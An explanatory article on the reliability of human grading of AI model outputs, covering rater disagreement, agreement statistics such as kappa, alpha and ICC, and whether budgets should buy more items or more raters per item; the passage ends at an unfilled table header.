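# How reliable is human grading of AI outputs? Inconsistent raters, results that do not repeat, and misread questions

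## What it means to grade an AI answer, and how agreement is measured

In human grading of AI outputs, people read what an AI model has produced and record how good it is. The outputs are mostly text from language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers rely on people because a computer can seldom check such answers against a key. Two good summaries of the same article, for example, may have hardly a sentence in common. Developers use the grades to help train the model or decide which of two models is better. Researchers usually treat the grades as measurements, but two people often grade the same answer differently, one person may grade it differently a few days later, and people who agree can still be wrong.

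A rater is a person who grades AI answers, also called an annotator, labeler or evaluator in papers. An item is a single thing to grade, either a question with one answer or a question with two answers to compare.

### What a rater sees and does

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers grade chatbot answers to patients' questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The rater first reads the question, assuming that a patient or parent is asking. The rater then searches for at least one web page they trust on the subject, though care providers may skip this step. Finally, the rater reads the answer and rates its overall accuracy on a three-level scale, where the middle level means mostly accurate with some errors. Cecil and Freedman told the raters that a single incorrect statement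 can make an otherwise accurate answer inaccurate, and that they did not have to look up the studies a chatbot cites.

After that verdict, the rater goes through the answer again section by section. A section is roughly a paragraph or a list item, and the average answer has eight. The rater marks each section as correct, incorrect, containing no medical facts, or disputed among doctors.

One of the training examples shows how hard an error can be to notice. A chatbot wrote that the US Department of Agriculture recommends killing a parasite in pork by freezing cuts less than six inches thick for 6 days at 20°F, 12 days at 10°F or 20 days at 5°F. The times get longer as the freezer gets colder, which makes no sense, and the department's real guidance has different figures. But the numbers look like those in an official table, so a rater who reads for tone and general plausibility will pass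 the answer.

Cecil and Freedman used direct rating, in which the rater scores one answer on a scale. The other common format is pairwise comparison, in which the rater chooses the better of two answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters saw a request with Response A and Response B side by side and chose among five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". The instructions stressed overall preference. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a simpler setup, in which each rater judged 450 comparisons in spreadsheets and chose each verdict from a dropdown menu. The letters A and B were shuffled on every row so that raters could not learn which model was which. Raters had to expand the cells to read long answers in full.

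Naive grading leaves out nearly all of these precautions. One rater reads the answer once, under short instructions, and enters one overall verdict that nobody checks. Cecil and Freedman observe that researchers often check for factual errors in roughly this way, with one rater and one pass. Their data show that a single overall verdict can hide errors. Among short answers with an error in every section, the most common overall grade was still "fully accurate". *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used a more careful process. Its 16 raters first practised on 20 pairs of reports whose correct grades the research team had already agreed on. At least three raters then judged each pair, and the majority decided the grade.

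### Where the grades go

The best-known use of human grading is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare answers from a model, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would prefer. They then adjust the first model until its answers get high scores from the reward model. The first model therefore learns to produce the kinds of answers raters prefer, including those they prefer by mistake.

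*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of such methods, treats human feedback as a mathematical function that takes a request and one or more answers and returns a grade. The survey describes this as a simplification, since different people may give contradictory grades to the same answer. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which most major papers on RLHF reported no figures for agreement between graders.

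Developers also use grades to compare models. If raters prefer the new version's answers to the old version's in 55% of pairs, the developer may well release the new version. Noise in the grades therefore makes the release decision less reliable.

A third use of human grades, checking automatic graders, has grown as language models have taken over much of the grading. The check usually consists of comparing the model's grades with a batch of human ones, and it can be limited. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, relies on one language model's grades for all its results. For free-form answers, the study compared that model with a single human rater on 200 answers. The rater was one of the paper's authors and not a clinician. The two agreed on 96.5% of the answers, which shows that the model grades much as this person does.

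*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) held its human raters to a stricter standard. Under a rule set in advance, it would call an automatic grader adequate only if the experts agreed well enough among themselves, with minimums of 0.80 and 0.667 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts reached 0.53 on one question and 0.49 on the other, so the paper gave no verdict. It also points out that one common test of automatic graders becomes easier to pass the more the experts disagree with each other.

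### Reliability, validity and reproducibility

Grades are reliable if they are consistent, whether or not they are right, and valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. If two raters both skim the passage on frozen pork and wrongly mark it correct, they agree perfectly, but their grade is not valid. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, James (2026) warns that high agreement can come from oversimplified or biased guidelines, and that low agreement can come from an item that really is ambiguous.

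Cecil and Freedman's raters produced a result similar to the pork case on a large scale. The raters of a section were unanimous 77% of the time, but they unanimously found an error in only six sections. The researchers then used a language model, GPT-5, to look for errors in the same answers. With the raters' unanimous verdicts as the answer key, only 2% of the errors the model flagged were correct, which would make it useless as a detector. When medical experts' rulings on the disputed sections were added to the key, 90% were correct. Both figures come from the same run, but only the second key covers the sections on which the raters had split.

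The 90% probably overstates the model's performance. Many of the passages the experts reviewed came from the model's own alarms, and the scores fell when Cecil and Freedman tried fresh runs whose alarms no expert had reviewed. The experts also read the earlier comments before giving a final verdict, and they often disagreed with each other. Still, 35% of their first verdicts, made without the comments, were "major error", which is hard to attribute entirely to suggestion. To a large extent, the first raters had agreed because they missed the same errors.

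Reproducibility is whether repeating a whole evaluation, typically with new raters, gives the same scores and conclusions. Researchers sometimes express it with CV*, a small-sample coefficient of variation across a study's original score and those of its repeats, where lower is better. An evaluation can have either reliability or reproducibility without the other. Raters on one team may agree closely because they have worked out a shared reading of vague instructions, while a team in another city agrees just as closely on a different reading and ranks a different model first. Raters may also disagree often on individual answers and still produce a stable average for each model, because their errors cancel out.

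### The parts of a grading error

In the Science Friday radio interview *A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2022), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described judgment as measurement with the human mind as the instrument. He gave the example of criminal judges, some of whom are harsher than others overall. Some are harsher with young defendants and others with old ones, and the same judge also varies between morning and afternoon. Kahneman calls this variability noise. Judgments can also have bias, which is an average error that is not zero.

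Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, turn much the same idea into a statistical model for people who label data. Put in terms of grading, and simplified, it is a sum:

grade = true quality of the answer + error that all raters share + this rater's severity + this rater's reaction to this item + variation of the occasion

Severity is the easiest part to see. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists grade 360 AI answers to mental-health messages on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. The most lenient psychiatrist gave an average score of 4.19 and the strictest gave 3.64. If every rater grades every answer, a gap like this affects all models' scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. But if different raters grade different answers, a model can score higher just because its answers happened to go to the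 lenient psychiatrist. Statistical models can estimate each rater's severity and correct for it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), which studies language models as graders, similarly separates errors that shift all scores up or down from errors that change the order of the answers.

A rater's reaction to a particular item does change the order, and it is hard to tell whether that reaction is an error or an opinion. One of the psychiatrists' scales measured how clearly an answer marked the limits of what an AI can do. The strictest rater gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 96% of those the most lenient rater gave a 4. In interviews, the strict psychiatrist explained that an answer earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the answer did not pose as therapy and suggested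 professional help. Neither had misread anything. They valued different things, so both could be satisfied with an answer that included the reminder but would disagree about one that did not.

Kahneman defines noise as *unwanted* variability, and cites film critics as people whose judgments should vary. Chew and colleagues allow for such variation in their model by treating a rater's stable reading of an item as part of the truth as that rater sees it when a task has no single right answer. They also describe separating opinions from mistakes by asking raters about their own past work. In the data they analyse, four people judged whether one sentence follows from another and wrote down their reasons. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's labels and reasons without knowing whose they were. If raters rejected a label they had given, it was a mistake by their own standard. Differences between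 items were the largest source of variation when Chew and colleagues counted departures from the consensus as errors, but nearly all of the variation they could trace was between raters when they counted self-rejected labels instead. With only four raters, this contrast is suggestive at best.

A single round of grading cannot reveal how much a rater's judgments vary from one occasion to the next. Chew and colleagues give the example of a rater who, out of fatigue or distraction, marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true on one day and false on another. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten raters repeated some of their comparisons after three days with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same response in 51 of 75. Higher consistency would be only limited evidence of good grading, since a rater can hold the same odd opinion every time.

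Shared error is different because adding raters does not remove it. If a hundred people all overlook the freezing times, their average grade will be very precise but wrong. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations on which a majority of human raters disagreed with a majority of three language models about the user's intent. It found that the humans systematically misapplied the written definitions. For example, several categories could apply to one conversation, but raters who labelled it "financial harm" did not also label it "non-violent crime". (The authors favour grading by AI and decided for themselves who had erred, though the mistake they describe is easy to believe.) Shared errors like these raise agreement between raters, so no agreement statistic will reveal them.

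### How agreement statistics work

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same grade. Raters who pay no attention can still score well on it. If nearly all the answers in a batch are good, two people who mark "good" without reading will nearly always agree.

Cohen's kappa, for two raters who sort the same items into categories, corrects for this:

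kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each gave verdicts at random, in the same proportions as in their actual grading. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance.

Two raters might each mark two batches of 100 answers as good or bad, one batch in which most answers are good and one in which about half are.

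| | Mostly good batch | Mixed batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters mark "good" | 80 | 45 |
| Both raters mark "bad" | 5 | 40 |
| Only the first rater marks "good" | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second rater marks "good" | 7 | 7 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |

In the mostly good batch, the first rater marks 88 answers good and the second marks 87. If they assigned those marks at random, they would both say "good" on 0.88 × 0.87, or 76.6%, of the answers and both say "bad" on 0.12 × 0.13, or 1.6%. The unrounded figures add up to a chance agreement of 78.1%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or 0.31. In the mixed batch, the raters mark 53 and 52 answers good, so chance agreement is only 50.1%, and the same 85% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.70.

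The formula reflects a real difference between the batches, even though the raters disagree on 15 answers in each. In the mostly good batch, the first rater marks 12 answers as bad, and the second agrees on 5 of them. In the mixed batch, the first rater marks 47 as bad, and the second agrees on 40. This difference matters a lot to anyone who employs raters to find bad answers, and percent agreement doesn't show it at all. Cecil and Freedman's medical raters are a real and more extreme case. Pairs of them also agreed 85% of the time, with 82% of all verdicts a joint "no error" and just 2% a joint "error". Their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.15.

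That last figure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters, even when some raters skip items, and on a numerical scale it can count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. James describes it as equivalent to kappa when two raters label every item, which is nearly true. In the mostly good batch, alpha is 0.318 and kappa is 0.314.

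The small gap arises because alpha pools both raters' grades to estimate chance agreement, and it widens when one rater is much stricter. If one rater gives every answer a 4 and the other gives every answer a 2, kappa is 0 and alpha is close to −1. The psychiatrists' alpha on the scale for an AI's limits was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret to mean that when one rater scored high, the others scored low. But a consistent difference in severity would be enough to produce a negative alpha, even if no rater reversed another's ranking of the answers.

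For scores on a scale, many researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. Over all eight scales, the ICC for a single psychiatrist's score was 0.269, meaning that about 27% of the variation reflected the answers and the other 73% reflected disagreement and measurement error. For the average of all three psychiatrists' scores, the ICC was 0.525. A paper should state which version of the ICC it used. Some versions measure whether raters give the same number, while others measure only whether their scores rise and fall together, so a rater who is always exactly one point stricter does not lower the ICC.

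The ICC, like kappa, depends on the batch of answers being graded. If the answers are all about equally good, even careful raters will get a low value. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) reports a negative ICC among experts who graded AI-written research plans. The paper lists too little difference between the plans as one possible cause, along with poor instructions and real ambiguity.

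### Why verbal labels for kappa mislead

Papers often translate these numbers into words. James traces the usual vocabulary to a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which would label the two batches above "fair" (0.31) and "substantial" (0.70). The same two people could get both labels by grading different sets of answers, so a higher label doesn't necessarily mean the raters were more careful. The meanings of the words also vary between papers. *AdversaBench* (2026), for example, calls values from 0.6 to 0.8 "moderate".

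When raters give nearly every item the same verdict, kappa can be almost meaningless as a description of the raters. In *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), two raters checked whether the request in each of 400 short scenarios was natural and answerable. One accepted 397 and the other 394, and they rejected no scenario in common. They agreed on 97.75% of the scenarios, but the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. The same problem can occur on scales with more than two steps. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for raters who chose exactly the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

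Researchers respond to such cases in opposite ways. *RupeeBias* (2026) and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omit kappa and report a substitute called PABAK, among other figures. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) treats its kappa of 0.29 as less misleading than the raw agreement of 95.1%, though both figures come from a comparison of how two companies' models fail, with no human raters. The right choice depends on the use. Raw agreement may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a set of translations is broadly acceptable, as in *RupeeBias*, but not for someone who needs raters to catch a rare dangerous answer. PABAK does not help in the second case because it only rescales raw agreement. With two categories, it equals twice the raw agreement minus one, which is 0.70 for both batches in the table.

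*RupeeBias* describes its PABAK values as "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale, which was made for kappa. With two categories, raw agreement above about 90% is enough for that label. The two raters in *PairPref* would also get it, with a PABAK of roughly 0.96, even though they never agreed on an objection.

A better report gives the counts themselves, as in the table above, with a margin of error. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), two raters disagreed on 4 of 660 answers about capital cities, and kappa was 0.988. They agreed at a higher rate on one question about 240 narratives, disagreeing only once, but kappa was 0.798 because hardly any narrative had the fault in question. For the same 240 narratives, they always agreed on whether the text asserted an arrest for arson, but agreed only 52.5% of the time on whether it was responsive. Because of that last figure, the authors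 dropped the analysis that would have relied on responsiveness.

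## What statistics predicts about relying on one rater

If two raters choose between two options and make their mistakes independently, their agreement rate implies how often each of them is right. Suppose that each is right with probability p. They agree when both are right, which happens in p² of cases, and when both are wrong, which happens in (1 − p)² of cases:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2. Two raters who agree on 73% of comparisons are therefore each right about 84% of the time, and a developer who relies on one of them gets the wrong verdict on roughly one item in six. (The equation has a second solution, 16%, because two raters who usually pick the worse answer also agree with each other.)

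A majority vote of three such raters is right when all three or exactly two of them are right, so its accuracy is p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 93%. Five raters reach 97%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if every voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

The counterpart for scores on a scale is the Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910. Let r be the reliability of one rater's scores, expressed as an intraclass correlation. Averaging K independent raters leaves the real differences between the answers alone and divides the error variance by K, so the average has a reliability of

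K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability rises when ratings are averaged. If one rater has a reliability of 0.4, three raters have 0.67 and five have 0.77, but reaching 0.9 takes 14. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study fit the formula, with a reliability of 0.269 for one and 0.525 for the average of three. *PainterBench* (2026), a drawing test for language models, applies the formula to an older collection in which 50 people rated the creativity of 11,075 drawings. One rating had a reliability of 0.39, and averaging eight, the median number per drawing, raises that to 0.84.

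These gains occur only if the extra raters are as good as the first ones and their errors are no more alike. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) uses five language models as graders. It treats the formula's result as an upper bound because the models come from different companies and may not be interchangeable.

### When extra raters don't help

Suppose 60% of raters misread a question and choose the wrong answer, while everyone else chooses the right one. A single rater is right 40% of the time, and adding more raters makes the majority verdict more likely to be wrong. A majority of three is right 35% of the time, a majority of five 32%, and a majority of 25 about 15%.

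A few such questions can distort the estimates for a whole batch. Suppose one question in five is of this kind, and raters are right 90% of the time on the others. One rater is then right on 80% of the batch. Two raters agree on 76% of it, so the equation above would give their accuracy as 86%. A majority of three is right on 85% of the batch, and a majority of five on 86%. Adding more raters then lowers accuracy towards 80%, because a very large panel gets every ordinary question right and every misread question wrong.

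Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that a real panel of five crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) was reliable but of little use for comparing models. The crowdworkers and three experts scored 1,600 news summaries, written by 16 systems, on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the crowdworkers' average score has a reliability of about 0.83 on each quality, which for relevance is higher than the experts' 0.71. But the correlations between the crowdworkers' average and the experts' average are only 0.006 to 0.072.

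The crowdworkers' scores varied with the article, but they differed between systems no more than chance would produce. Hiring more crowdworkers would have raised the reliability further without helping anyone rank the systems. Narayanan does not identify the cause and does not claim that the experts were right. The experts saw one another's first scores before giving their final ones, which made it easier for them to agree. Still, unless all 16 systems were equally good, scores that don't vary with the system can't be used to rank them.

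### How rater error hides a real difference

Even purely random errors matter when a developer compares two models. Suppose that the new model's answer is truly better on 60% of items. A rater votes for the new model when it is better and the rater is right, or when it is worse and the rater is wrong:

observed win rate = 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p)

When p is 84%, the 60% win rate appears as 56.8%, because random error multiplies the margin over 50% by 2p − 1, which here is 0.68.

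A smaller margin takes more comparisons to detect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for the number needed, which is 2.63 divided by the square of the margin. That many comparisons give a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the models are equal. Raters who never err would need 263 comparisons to detect the 60% win rate, while raters who are right 84% of the time would need about 570. If the developer stops at 200, the chance of detecting the difference is about 81% with perfect raters and slightly less than 50% with the real ones.

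The increase can be calculated from the agreement rate. Since 2p − 1 is the square root of 2 × agreement − 1, rater error multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 1 / (2 × agreement − 1). The denominator is PABAK for two categories, so PABAK is useful for calculating the increase, as long as the errors are independent.

| Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of a majority of three | A true 60% win rate appears as | Comparisons needed with one rater each |
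|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 81% | 54.5% | 1,315 |
| 70% | 82% | 91% | 56.3% | 658 |
| 73% | 84% | 93% | 56.8% | 572 |
| 80% | 89% | 96% | 57.7% | 438 |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | 58.9% | 329 |

Small margins are common. Lee examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, 17.6% had a win rate within ten points of 50%. On a similar site for AI-written code, 41% of comparisons were that close. An observed win rate of 55% takes about 1,050 votes to establish. Lee concludes that evaluations are often inconclusive because they have too few judgments, rather than because the models are equal.

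Lee's advice to estimate the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes is less convincing. A win rate from 50 votes has a margin of error of about 14 points, so a pilot result of 56% is compatible with either no difference or a large one.

These predictions apply to errors that affect both models equally. If raters favour something that only one model does, such as writing longer answers, their errors can push the win rate to the wrong side of 50%, and a larger sample then makes the wrong result look more certain.

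### One grade on more items, or more grades per item

A developer with money for 600 grades could buy one grade for each of 600 items or three for each of 200. If the true win rate is 60% and each rater is right 84% of the time, taking the majority of three grades raises the measured margin above 50% from 6.8 points to 8.6, a gain of 27%. But using a third as many items increases the random variation in the measured win rate by 73%. The developer would detect the advantage about 91% of the time with single grades and about 68% of the time with majorities of three.

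Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a general version of this result. They compare two classifiers, programs that sort items into two classes, on a test set labelled by people. When the classifiers disagree about an item, the human label matches one of them, so the item works like a pairwise comparison. The classifier that matches more of these labels is judged better. For a large enough labelling budget, the chance of picking the truly better classifier is highest with one label per item.

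The main idea is the same trade-off as in the example. With m labels per item, the noise grows by √m relative to spending the same budget on single labels, while the visible margin grows by the factor

(2M − 1) / (2q − 1)

where q is the accuracy of one label and M that of the majority. For three labels, this factor equals 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 1.5, while √3 is about 1.73. That argument compares upper bounds on the probability of error, and one bound could be looser than the other. Dorner and Hardt therefore base the proof on Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the probability of error shrinks as the test set grows. The proof covers large budgets only, but in a computer search of nearly five billion smaller cases, one label was consistently best.

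Asking for a third grade only when the first two differ gives the same verdicts as a full panel of three, with fewer grades. With 73% agreement, it takes an average of 2.27 grades per item, so the noise grows by 51% for the same 27% gain in margin. Single grades are still better in this example, though Dorner and Hardt leave open whether adaptive schemes like this could be competitive.

Their theorem requires that, on every item, a rater drawn from the pool is more likely to be right than wrong, where "right" means the answer that a majority of the whole pool would give. Labels must also be independent of each other, and label errors must not favour the worse classifier. The theorem does not protect against errors that most raters share. If 60% of the pool misreads a question, the first condition is still met, because the misreading counts as the right answer. Dorner and Hardt also make an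 exception for cases where finding new items is expensive or where a model's exact accuracy matters more than its rank.

Studies with real ratings support this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) simulated studies by sampling from a pool with three human ratings per item, then checked how stable the resulting rankings of systems were. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on each of half as many. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) aimed instead to predict how a panel of raters would vote on emotion in conversations. Spreading the budget over more items worked better than concentrating it on fewer in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and the advantage was statistically significant in 14. A second label on the same item helped, but less than half as much as the first.

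Training a model is a different problem from comparing two finished ones. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled errors to the labels of handwritten digits and trained classifiers on them. With more errors, relabeling old examples helped more, compared with adding new ones. Dorner and Hardt cite work on language models that found the opposite at realistic error rates, so their theorem doesn't settle how to collect grades for a reward model.

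### Simulations that favour more raters

A group at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology recommends more raters per item, often more than ten. Its studies treat the split of opinion as the right answer, so if 60% of people find a comment offensive, a good model should reproduce that 60%. One rater's verdict is a very poor estimate of that figure, with a standard error of 49 percentage points. The error falls to 15 points with ten raters and 5 points with a hundred.

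In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted a simulator to real collections of human ratings. The simulator generates a set of human responses and the responses of two artificial models. Model A draws from the same distribution as the humans, and model B from a slightly distorted one, so A is better by construction. They then varied the number of items (N) and the number of responses per item (K) to find out when a statistical test would detect that A was better.

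The best split between items and raters per item depended on the score used to compare the models. The mean absolute error, which measures how far a model's average response on each item is from the human average, improved most with more raters. Even with 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item to detect the difference between models. Another score counts the items on which model A comes closer to the human responses than model B, and it improved most with more items. If A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, the item counts for A, and it still does if a new group of raters changes A's error to 0.11. Measuring that item more precisely would therefore rarely change the count.

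Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the method to ratings in categories, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 grades and up to 500 raters per item. They conclude that adding raters is often more effective than adding items, and that 1,000 grades or fewer can be enough. This is true of a score that compares how raters and models spread their responses over the categories. When they scored accuracy against the majority vote, the best number of raters per item (K) was 1 or 2 on four of the five real datasets. This is partly because the simulated models also answer each item K times. Taking the majority vote over model B's answers removes most of its random errors, so B catches up with A.

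Some of the winning designs would make odd evaluations because they cover so few items. On a dataset of social media comments, the smallest sufficient budget was 1,000 grades with 120 raters per item, enough for only eight comments. On a set of tweets about jobs, it was 250 grades with 240 raters per item, enough for one tweet. These designs work in the simulation because it applies model B's random distortion to every item. Real models may differ on programming questions but hardly at all on recipes, and a single item can't show that, however many people rate it. Pandita and colleagues did not check their results on newly collected ratings, which they say was beyond their budget.

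In *Building better AI benchmarks*, their plain-language summary of this work, Korn and Welty (2026) write that one, three or five raters are often too few. But they advise adding items if the goal is to check whether a model matches the majority vote. On that point, they agree with Dorner and Hardt.

### What changes when the same people rate many items

Both sides had treated each grade as independent of the grades on other items, but a strict rater is strict on every item they grade. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) drop the independence assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They draw items and raters at random from an existing dataset, with repeats allowed, to create many artificial datasets. This method, called bootstrapping, uses real ratings instead of generating them from a formula.

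The analysis used three datasets. DICES has 350 chatbot conversations, and all 123 raters judged the safety of every one. D3code has 4,554 texts that 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The Stanford toxicity dataset has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters. The comments were grouped into batches of 20, and the same few people rated every comment in a batch.

The researchers drew the raters in three ways:

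- **Whole panel.** They draw a group of raters once and use its ratings on every item, so each person's habits carry over. Only DICES allows this.
- **Item by item.** They draw raters afresh for each item from the people who rated it, which ignores habits.
- **Batch by batch.** They draw batches of comments, then items and raters within each batch, so habits carry over inside the batch.

For each artificial dataset, they drew human ratings and then a second set of ratings on the same items to serve as model A's responses. They made model B like A, but changed a fraction of its responses at random. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of budget and K, with eight ways of scoring the models. The table gives the smallest budget, in grades, at which the test detected the difference when 30% of B's responses were changed, with the best K at that budget in brackets. Precision is the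 share of items given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of items deserving a label that get it. Precision, recall and accuracy all treat the majority vote as the truth.

| Dataset and way of drawing raters | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, whole panel | 5,000 (40) | not detected | 2,500 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| DICES, item by item | 5,000 (40) | 50,000 (1) | 2,500 (40) | 1,000 (40) |
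| D3code, item by item | 10,000 (100) | 25,000 (1) | 5,000 (1) | 1,000 (100) |
| Toxicity, item by item | 500 (1) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (1) | 500 (9) |
| Toxicity, batch by batch | 2,500 (1) | 2,500 (1) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) |

On the toxicity data, taking raters' habits into account raised the number of grades needed for the accuracy metric from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, the number needed for the mean absolute error stayed at 1,000, but the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100. Studies that treat all grades as independent therefore tend to overstate what a given number of grades can show.

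Pandita and colleagues advise dataset builders to consider more raters per item, but one rater per item was the best choice in 12 of the 39 cases where the test detected a difference. These 12 include accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on the toxicity data, under both ways of drawing raters. When the researchers changed only 20% of model B's responses, making the difference between the models smaller, as it usually is for developers, one rater per item was best in 14 of 37 cases.

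The toxicity results may partly reflect a shortage of raters. Only five people rated each comment, so a simulated panel of 20 repeats the same opinions several times. When the researchers cut DICES down to five raters, its results resembled those for toxicity. The results for accuracy also depend on the simulator. In *Forest vs Tree*, the best K for accuracy was 1 on DICES and 2 on D3code. With resampled ratings, it was 40 on DICES and 100 on D3code. The same group got these very different answers for the same datasets and nominally the same score, which is a reason to distrust any precise recommendation for K.

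### What the choice depends on

Much of the dispute depends on whether an item has one right answer. A chatbot's statement about the dose of a drug is right or wrong, and if most raters can tell which, it is better to use extra grades on other statements. Whether a joke is offensive may have no answer beyond the proportion of people who find it offensive. A developer who wants a model to reflect that proportion needs many raters to grade the same joke.

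The case for collecting one grade per item is stronger when comparing two models, but it doesn't justify using a single rater, because Dorner and Hardt assume a new random rater for every grade. If one person grades everything, that person's preferences affect the result however many items there are. Suppose that raters' preferences typically shift a model's win rate by 5 percentage points up or down. With 600 items, the choice of items adds chance variation of about 2 points, and the total error with one rater is about 5.4 points. If ten raters grade 60 items each, the total error falls to about 2.6 points for the same number of grades.

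A test set with one grade per item also makes it impossible to measure how much raters disagree. Dorner and Hardt therefore recommend first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, and using them to revise the instructions and the choice of raters before buying single labels in bulk. This pilot can reveal questions that raters disagree on, but it will miss a question that nearly all of them misread in the same way.

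## How often raters agree in practice, and why they differ

When several people grade the same AI answers, as in the pilots that Dorner and Hardt recommend, researchers can measure how often the grades match. Developers have published these agreement rates since the first large RLHF projects. For *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI hired raters to choose the better of two summaries. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) describes the making of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The raters who supplied its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and raters in a separate group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time.

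*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai et al., 2022), from Anthropic, found that crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) reported agreement of 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Agreement was higher when one of the two models was clearly better.

### Agreement in recent grading programmes

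More recent programmes often use experts and harder material. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test in which models do professional work from 44 occupations, such as making spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Experts in each occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by people. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the experts wrote down their reasons. Two experts agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues judge the grader by how close its 66% comes to the 71% agreement between experts.

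In HealthBench, a test of AI answers to health questions, physicians judge whether an answer meets a single written criterion, for instance about referring an emergency or asking for missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians across 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged on one criterion. Nearly all the cases had exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

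*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines rater agreement on ordinary chatbot requests, using the individual grades from two datasets that had previously released only combined grades. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, three to five raters score each of two answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the difference between a rater's two scores gives that rater's preference. In MultiPref, four raters compare the two answers directly and mark whether the better one is slightly or significantly better. The paper reports a weighted kappa for both datasets, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Strong preferences for opposite answers therefore count 16 times as much as verdicts one step apart.

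Two benchmarks from 2026 report how often all the raters on a panel agree. In *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models played characters in social situations, such as a strained reunion between two former colleagues. At least three trained raters compared each pair of replies and had to justify their choices in writing. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents UPHELD, a collection of conversations written by professional scriptwriters. Five raters compared a model's next line with the scriptwriter's for content and style, and judged whether the model's line was reasonable.

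*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports a much higher figure. Nine raters scored 300 answers by a small version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.967 across all pairs.

| Source | Task | Raters per item | Possible verdicts | Reported agreement |
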